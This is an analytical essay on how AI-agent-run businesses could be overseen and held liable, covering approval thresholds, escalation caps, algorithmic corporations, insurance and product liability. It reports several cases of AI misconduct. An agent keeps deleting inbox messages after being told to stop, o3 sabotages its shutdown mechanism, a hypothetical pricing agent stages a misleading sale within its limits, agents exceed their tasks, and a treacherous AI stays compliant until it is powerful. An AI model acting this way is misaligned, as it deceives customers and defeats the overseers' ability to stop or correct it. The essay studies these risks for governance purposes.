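Some people stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that weak human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, including some of the same cases, the approval request did not show what the command would do. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run. These are all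 reports of failures, so they do not show how often unread approvals cause harm.

### Deciding in advance

The director does not have to read every decision. The head of a supermarket chain never sees most of its orders, but sets budgets, decides who may sign what and asks about exceptions. The wholesaler's director could similarly set out in writing the AI's purposes, its limits and when it must ask a person, as Baum and colleagues recommend. The director could also examine the riskiest decisions and keep the power to stop the business.

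Blycha and colleagues describe an architecture in which the responsible person approves rules that serve as "judgment written in advance". Software separate from the agent then allows each act, denies it, forwards it to another system or escalates it to the person. They compare that person to an investor who sets the prices at which to buy and sell shares. A trade within those settings can fairly be considered the investor's own, even if it happens in a fraction of a second while the investor is asleep.

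The comparison works well for napkins, where price and quantity are most of what matters. It works less well for a supply contract, which can go wrong in ways nobody thought to list. The supermarket comparison is also imperfect, because the chain's managers rely on hundreds of buyers who question odd instructions and make different mistakes. Four agents running on the same model could apply one misunderstanding to thousands of decisions within hours.

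The separate software matters because an agent might not follow an instruction to ask first. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

Yan also tested whether people set useful limits. 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages. One group approved or refused each action. A second group decided only on actions that an AI reviewer referred to them. A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, including spending money and deleting things.

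The people who wrote rules did worst, blocking about 40 per cent of the unrequested actions, compared with 54 per cent in the group with the AI reviewer and 60 per cent in the group that saw everything. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions, and when the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. The AI reviewer referred all seven unrequested actions to the people in its group, but they approved 46 per cent of them.

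The experiment put no real money or data at risk, and some of the unrequested actions, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, were harmless or even helpful. Yan also recruited some of the rule-writers later, outside the original random assignment, and the gap between them and the group with the AI reviewer was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The way the rules failed is still relevant to the wholesaler, because a director who answers "ask me" to every difficult question has decided almost nothing in advance and will face the same choices later, when tired.

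People may direct agents better when they consider a whole plan. Hyrax reports that the Claude Code users who approved 97 per cent of single requests rejected 39 per cent of the agent's plans. This may be because plans need correcting more often, but a plan also shows what a series of commands is meant to achieve. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic data suggesting that experienced users let agents act without approval more often, but also interrupt them more often. The wholesaler's director might spend Monday morning reviewing the agents' purchasing plan for the week and not check routine orders for napkins.

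### The same day with thresholds

Suppose the director sets four limits, which separate software enforces:

- The agents may spend $20,000 a day in total.
- No price may rise by more than 5 per cent in a day.
- Any order above $1,000 and any contract with a new supplier goes to the director.
- Any statement about whether a product is safe goes to the director.

The software refuses anything that breaks the first two limits. Under the other two, 60 decisions go to the director on an ordinary day. At five minutes each, these take five hours, which leaves three hours for reading complaints, sampling other decisions and revising the limits.

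Suppose six of the day's ten harmful decisions are among the 60, and the director recognises two-thirds of the harmful decisions they read. The director then stops four a day. With the same skill and a random sample of 200, the director would on average see one harmful decision every ten days and stop one every fifteen. Thresholds therefore let the director stop about sixty times as many harmful decisions without reading any faster.

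This result depends on harmful decisions being large or unusual. If only one of the ten harmful decisions crossed a threshold, the director would stop two every three days. That is still far more than with the random sample, but a small share of the harm. The result also depends on keeping escalations rare. If the business grew tenfold and 600 decisions a day reached the director, five hours would allow 30 seconds for each, about what Johnson-Seck spent on a foreclosure document.

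Blycha and colleagues anticipate this failure and propose a maximum rate of escalation. If the agents exceeded it, the software would narrow what they could do or require a second person's approval. Because an agent can copy itself, the maximum would apply to the whole group, and no agent could approve a request from a copy it had made. Agents could not suppress an escalation. After an approval, the software would carry out only the exact act the person had approved.

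These are sensible protections, but the cap costs money whenever it takes effect. If the wholesaler's software stopped accepting new suppliers after the director's sixtieth decision, the business might miss a good deal that afternoon. The owner would then have a reason to raise the thresholds so that fewer decisions reached the director, or to tell the director to hurry. A law could set a minimum review time for the most serious decisions, though a director could wait out that time without reading.

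Blycha and colleagues would also have a program study the director's past answers. The program could begin to refuse or narrow similar requests automatically, but it could not widen an agent's authority by itself. For requests the director had always approved, it could propose a new rule, which the director would have to accept. The rule would save time if the director had good reasons for those approvals, but it would make careless approvals permanent if the director had given them out of fatigue.

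The software records every approval against a named person, so a director could not later deny giving it. The record would help a court decide whom to blame for a bad contract, but Blycha and colleagues accept that their design cannot ensure that the person thinks before approving. An inspector could check the record for signs of trouble, such as 60 approvals in ten minutes.

### What the limits miss

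An agent can cause harm without crossing any limit set for it. Blycha and colleagues discuss the legal scholar Noam Kolt's example of an agent that makes an online business profitable through dubious practices. Misleading prices could comply with both a spending ceiling and a list of approved trading partners. For example, the wholesaler's pricing agent could raise the price of cups by 5 per cent a day for two weeks, nearly doubling it, and then advertise a half-price sale. No single increase would break the director's limit, and cafés would pay about the original price while believing they had a bargain.

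A monthly limit on price rises would prevent this trick, but the director would have to think of it first. Blycha and colleagues cite the computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that an AI system often pushes whatever its objective leaves out to an extreme. Agents told to raise profit may therefore find gaps in the rules more often than chance would suggest. Blycha and colleagues would add a second program for obligations that depend on context. It would judge each act against a standard in ordinary language, such as whether a price misleads customers, and escalate the doubtful ones. That could catch the false sale if the program checked the earlier prices as well as the advertisement.

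A series of acceptable steps can also produce a result the director would forbid. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside that action. One of the wholesaler's agents might estimate which cafés are about to run out of cups, another might set a separate price for each café, and a third might send the offers. The director has allowed all three activities, but together they result in the highest prices for the cafés that need cups most urgently.

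Agents can exceed a task without breaking any rule. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed inside their permitted workspace but did more there than expected. The wholesaler's purchasing agent could use its daily budget to start stocking party balloons, $900 at a time. The director would learn of the new line of business from the monthly accounts or the warehouse.

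Software that enforces a limit must also identify what the limit covers. In a separate test, Yan used an AI model to sort agents' tools by what they do, such as spending or deleting, and simulated rules that banned each kind of action. The rules missed 14 per cent of the tools they should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4 per cent of the others. At the wholesaler, the reply "yes, plenty of our customers use them for soup" to a café is a statement about safety, but a filter that looks for words such as "safe" or "heat" would let it through.

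The director's last resort is to stop the business, which works only if someone or something notices the trouble in time. If the agents trade around the clock, they make more than 800 decisions an hour, or about 6,700 while the director sleeps for eight hours. The daily budget would limit what they could spend overnight, but not how many cafés they could mislead. An automatic halt triggered by signs such as a sudden rise in refunds would help, and it could still let orders that cafés had already placed go through.

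The director also needs information that the agents do not write or filter. Cafés could have a phone number that a person answers, and the warehouse could report unexpected deliveries. A few complaints might reveal the false sale sooner than thousands of lines of the pricing agent's log, but by then some cafés would already have paid for cups they did not need.

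## Making the AI-run company itself answer for harm

Even a director who sets sensible limits will miss some harm, and punishing the director afterwards may not change what the agents do next. Arbel and colleagues therefore argue that holding humans accountable is necessary but not enough. They ask readers to imagine a law that could punish only Walmart when one of its employees murdered people. Walmart might screen its staff more carefully, but the employee knew the plan and could have prevented the deaths by not carrying it out.

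They see AI agents in much the same way. An agent asked to organise a poetry reading picks the venue, guests and date. Its goals come from its training and several sets of instructions, so they rarely match its user's exactly. The algorithmic corporation is meant to let the law act on such agents directly.

### How an algorithmic corporation would work

If the cup wholesaler became an algorithmic corporation, it would work like this:

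1. The owner forms the corporation and discloses who they are. If they sell it, the sale takes effect only when the public register records it.
2. The owner gives one AI agent, the manager, a secret digital key. With this key, the manager can sign contracts, spend money and settle lawsuits in the corporation's name.
3. The manager issues narrower certificates to the other agents. These work like the credentials in other registration schemes, with limits that a supplier can check against a public registry.
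4. If the corporation breaks a contract or injures someone, a court can take its money and other property to pay for the damage.

Any act that carries a valid certificate counts as the corporation's own. An ordinary employer can sometimes escape liability by showing that an employee acted outside their job, but the wholesaler could not use this defence for its purchasing agent, because the agent would not legally be a separate actor.

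The owner would keep limited liability. Arbel and colleagues argue that making owners pay for harm they had no practical way to prevent would not deter it, and that limited liability would encourage people to use the new form. Courts could still hold an owner liable for underfunding the corporation, mixing its money with their own or ordering the wrongdoing. If this proved too lenient, they would accept greater or even unlimited liability for owners.

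### Why a fine might change what the agents do

The proposal depends on the claim that agents need money and computing power whatever their goals, so a fine that takes some of these away should deter them. Arbel and colleagues call this the resource constraint thesis.

The same pressure should make the manager careful about which agents it trusts. Arbel and colleagues imagine one agent told to book a flight to Istanbul and another told to book one to Copenhagen. If the Istanbul agent holds the key, it might let the other compare taxi fares to the airport but not buy tickets, and it could offer computing time in return. If a manager trusted the wrong agents, they would spend the corporation's money on other goals until it ran out. The surviving corporations would mostly be those whose agents worked towards compatible goals, so a fine on one of these corporations would affect the agents behind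 the harm. Courts would not need to know how many agents there were or what goals each one had.

This assumes that agents have fairly stable goals. Arbel and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. It resisted less when told to let "the machine" be shut down instead of "yourself". The result suggests that models can act to keep themselves running, and that a small change in wording can alter what they do. An agent this sensitive to wording may not respond consistently to fines.

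The owner's right to the profits is another difficulty. If the owner withdraws everything the wholesaler earns, an agent with its own goals gains little by protecting the corporation's money. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that owners might let successful agents spend some of the assets on their own goals, as a kind of salary. An agent that pursues only the profit it was told to make would not need this salary, since a fine already reduces that profit.

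Competition also rewards profitable companies, even when they break the law. Fines can correct this only when victims notice the harm, find the company and sue.

### Why the form would have to be compulsory

Arbel and colleagues expect some businesses to demand certificates even if no law requires it, because they want to know whom they can sue. But a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle had no chance to check for a certificate. Dishonest agents may forge certificates, and people buying illegal goods prefer sellers they cannot identify. Even honest businesses may not ask for certificates, since checking costs money and could lose them a sale.

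They would therefore require AI agents to take economically significant actions through a registered corporation, and require businesses that deal with these agents to check their certificates. A business that failed to check might share liability for the harm. A milder version would cover only areas such as finance, healthcare and driving.

In a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the same scholars apply this argument to Argentina's draft, which would make an automated company pay for harm its agents cause. They say that without registries and keys, this rule "cannot find its defendant". A café may know that an agent misled it but not which company the agent worked for. Compulsory certificates would help identify agents that obey the rule, but not those that avoid registers.

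### Treacherous agents and gradual disempowerment

LoPucki argues that companies without human controllers greatly increase the danger from AI. Arbel and colleagues reply to two versions of this worry.

An AI system might behave well until it is powerful enough to pursue harmful goals openly, and a corporation would help it gather resources in the meantime. Arbel and colleagues answer that such a system would seek resources anyway, and that courts can see and confiscate what a registered corporation owns. They add that a lawful way to prosper makes rebellion less attractive, and that other AI-run corporations that benefit from trade would have a reason to help stop it. This argument is persuasive for systems that still need banks and courts, but much weaker for one that can do its greatest harm in a single step, because confiscation would come only after the harm. The other corporations might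 also run on the same model and share its faults.

The worry about gradual disempowerment is that successful AI-run corporations would come to own much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues reply that the profits from automation might otherwise go to a few AI companies. They add that governments could tax the corporations and share the money, and that voters could keep AI out of critical sectors or let a corporation grow only after it had earned trust. But these measures depend on voters keeping the power that Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose.

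### When the company cannot pay

Liability also fails to deter a company that has little to lose. The economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that someone with $30,000 will treat a possible liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because they cannot pay more than they have.

Suppose the wholesaler has $100,000, and its purchasing agent finds a cheap new source of cups. There is a 1 per cent chance each year that a toxic lining will poison cafés' customers and cause $10 million of harm. Laboratory tests costing $20,000 a year would cut the chance to 0.2 per cent. That would reduce the expected harm by $80,000 a year, so the tests are worth buying. But the wholesaler can lose only $100,000, so the tests would reduce its own expected loss by 0.008 × $100,000, or $800 a year, and an agent told to maximise profit would skip them.

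In Shavell's notation, the socially best level of care *x* minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*, where *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident and *L* is the harm. A company with assets *y* smaller than *L* will roughly minimise *x* + *p*(*x*)*y*. The wholesaler would buy the tests only if its assets exceeded $2.5 million ($20,000 / 0.008).

That figure assumes strict liability, under which the company pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, a company that took proper care would owe nothing, so the tests would save the wholesaler $1,000 and become worthwhile at $2 million. This makes the problem somewhat smaller, but victims would have to prove carelessness, which is hard when the only evidence is the agents' logs.

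A legislature could require AI-run companies to hold minimum assets or carry insurance. The table shows the wholesaler's expected yearly cost under strict liability, assuming insurers set premiums equal to the claims they expect to pay.

| Arrangement | Without tests | With tests | Cheaper choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100,000 in assets, no insurance | $1,000 | $20,200 | No tests |
| $3 million in assets, no insurance | $30,000 | $26,000 | Tests |
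| Full insurance, and the insurer can check for tests | $100,000 | $40,000 | Tests |
| Full insurance, and the insurer cannot check | $100,000 | $120,000 | No tests |

A minimum asset requirement works in this example, but it also keeps out careful newcomers. A wholesaler that tests its cups creates only $20,000 of expected harm a year, which it might easily cover, yet a $2.5 million requirement would stop it from opening. The money may also be gone when victims need it, since a failing company spends its capital before it closes. Delaware's draft addresses this by requiring the company to hold enough capital at all times, but somebody still has to notice when it no longer does.

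Insurance requires much less money at the start. Few owners would buy it voluntarily, because 99 per cent of a $10 million policy would cover losses that the wholesaler could never pay itself. A state could require a company without human directors to prove that it had cover before registering, and could set the amount by line of business. The premium would also discourage businesses that do more harm than good. A wholesaler that skipped the tests and earned less than $100,000 a year before its premium would have to start testing or close.

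The last row of the table shows the main weakness of insurance. If the insurer cannot tell whether the wholesaler tests its cups, it charges the same premium either way, and the wholesaler saves nothing by testing. Shavell (2004), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, concludes that compulsory insurance may then be worse than minimum asset requirements. An insurer can ask for a laboratory report on the cups, but will find it harder to judge whether an AI agent negotiates honestly, especially if the developer changes the underlying model every few months.

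Thousands of wholesalers might also use the same model and make the same mistake in the same week, so an insurer could not count on premiums from customers without claims to cover the rest. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) warns that one failure of a powerful model could do more damage than any insurer can pay for. Insurance is therefore better suited to harms like poisoned cups than to harms like a pandemic.

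The law could instead make shareholders pay whatever the company cannot, in proportion to their holdings. Someone who owned a tenth of the wholesaler would owe a tenth of the unpaid damages. This would give owners a strong reason to supervise the company, but it would discourage people from investing in risky new businesses. It would also fail if the shareholders were companies with no assets that owned one another, whereas an insurer can pay a victim without knowing who owns the wholesaler.

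### Giving AI systems something to lose

People ultimately own the assets of an algorithmic corporation. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes letting AI systems at least as capable as humans own property themselves, make contracts and sue people who harm them.

They argue that under current law, such a system's developer owns it and will normally retrain or replace it if its goals differ from the developer's. A capable system that foresees this has a reason to resist, and threatening it with further penalties does little to deter it because it already expects to lose everything. A right not to be switched off would not solve the problem, since people could not credibly promise to respect it as AI systems grew more powerful.

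Salib and Goldstein think trade would work better because both sides gain from it. People might give an AI system computing power in return for a cure for a disease. No court could enforce a promise not to destroy the other side, since nobody would be left to sue. But a long series of small bargains could make peace more valuable than an attack. Suppose an attack would bring a system $1 million at once and trade would bring it $100,000 a year. If we ignore interest and the risk that the attack fails, the system would earn more from trade only if it expected trade to last more than ten years.

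The argument depends mainly on whether people will have anything to sell for that long. Salib and Goldstein argue that people may keep a comparative advantage even when AI systems do every job better, because the systems' time will be too valuable to spend on some tasks. That makes some trade likely but does not guarantee that the trade will be worth more than what a system could take by force. They acknowledge that these rights are "not a panacea".

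### Treating the AI as a product

The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, wants US states to treat frontier AI models as products and their developers as manufacturers. Its model bill, *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), published in July, says that an AI model is not a legal person and may not be treated as one "for any purpose". The term "frontier model" covers general-purpose models that could cause death, serious injury or major disruption to infrastructure if they ran without meaningful human control.

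Other American bills against AI personhood have had different motives. According to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), the sponsor of Ohio's bill, when asked how anyone could be sure that AI would never have inner experience, answered that human beings bear God's image. Tsalidis makes the practical argument that developers control the design, training data and tests, but use contracts to pass liability to smaller firms that cannot fix the model.

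The bill would rule out the rights that Salib and Goldstein propose. It might still allow the algorithmic corporation, in which the company is the legal person and the AI only manages it.

The bill's main advantage for the poisoned customers is that it gives them a defendant who can pay. If a defect in the model helped cause the harm, they could sue its developer, any distributor and the wholesaler. They could collect the full $10 million from any one of these whose conduct was a proximate cause, meaning close enough to the harm for the law to hold it responsible. The defendants would then divide the cost among themselves. Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), a summary of the bill, says that liability falls only on frontier developers. But the bill also covers deployers, which it defines as anyone who uses a frontier model, so the wholesaler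 could be liable too.

To decide whether a model was defective, a court would consider whether it gave a person a "genuine capacity" to understand, direct and overrule it in time to prevent the harm. A stop button that nobody could use under real working conditions would not be enough to clear the developer. Developers would have to keep logs and test results for at least six years, and a court could hold missing records against them. The bill would give developers a reason to make human control possible, but it would not require the wholesaler's owner to exercise that control.

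It would also leave gaps. Suppose the owner told the purchasing agent to buy the cheapest cups available and ignored the agent's warning about the lining. The model worked properly, so the customers might have a claim only against a company with $100,000. A supplier with an unpaid invoice would probably get no help either, because American product liability law generally does not cover purely financial losses.

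Shavell observed that making a related party liable reduces risk if that party has assets at stake and can control whoever causes the harm. An AI developer can probably train a model not to invent safety claims, but the wholesaler is better placed to have its cups tested. The bill's shared liability fits cases where both could have done more to prevent the harm. *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) proposes strict liability for developers in extreme cases, though even a very large company could not pay for the worst of them.

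### Using company liability and a responsible human together

Making the company liable and naming a responsible human can undermine each other. A legislature that relies on the company's assets to compensate victims may see less need for anyone to supervise the agents, and if it names a responsible human, the company may be able to pass the blame to that person. But the two measures also complement each other, because a company can pay victims far more than most directors could, while a director can explain decisions to a court and go to prison. Shavell thought a combination of remedies would probably work best because each is imperfect, and noted that prison can deter people who have too little money to fear a lawsuit.

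Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, proposes a combination in which AI systems run operating companies inside a holding company that people control and that carries the ultimate liability. Victims of an operating company could then also sue the holding company, but it too may be short of money, and the people who control it may be inattentive. The law would still have to specify those people's duties.

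Insurers could do some of the checking that registrars cannot. A $5,000 inspection of the wholesaler would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of a $10 million claim by 0.05 percentage points, so the insurer has a reason to inspect the company and ask the director to halt the purchasing agent on the spot. The law could also make the director personally liable if the company traded without insurance. A registrar can easily check whether a policy is in force, and even a director who knows little about the agents could reasonably be held responsible for keeping the company insured.

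Insurance would not, however, give the owner much reason to pay someone to actually direct the business. Once the wholesaler tests its cups, its premium is $20,000 a year, so a director with real duties would cost $200,000 and save at most $20,000, even by removing all the remaining risk. The owner would buy the tests and the policy and leave the agents in charge, and the customers would be well protected. A legislature that wanted people to direct businesses for some other reason, such as keeping economies dependent on human judgement, would have to require it separately.
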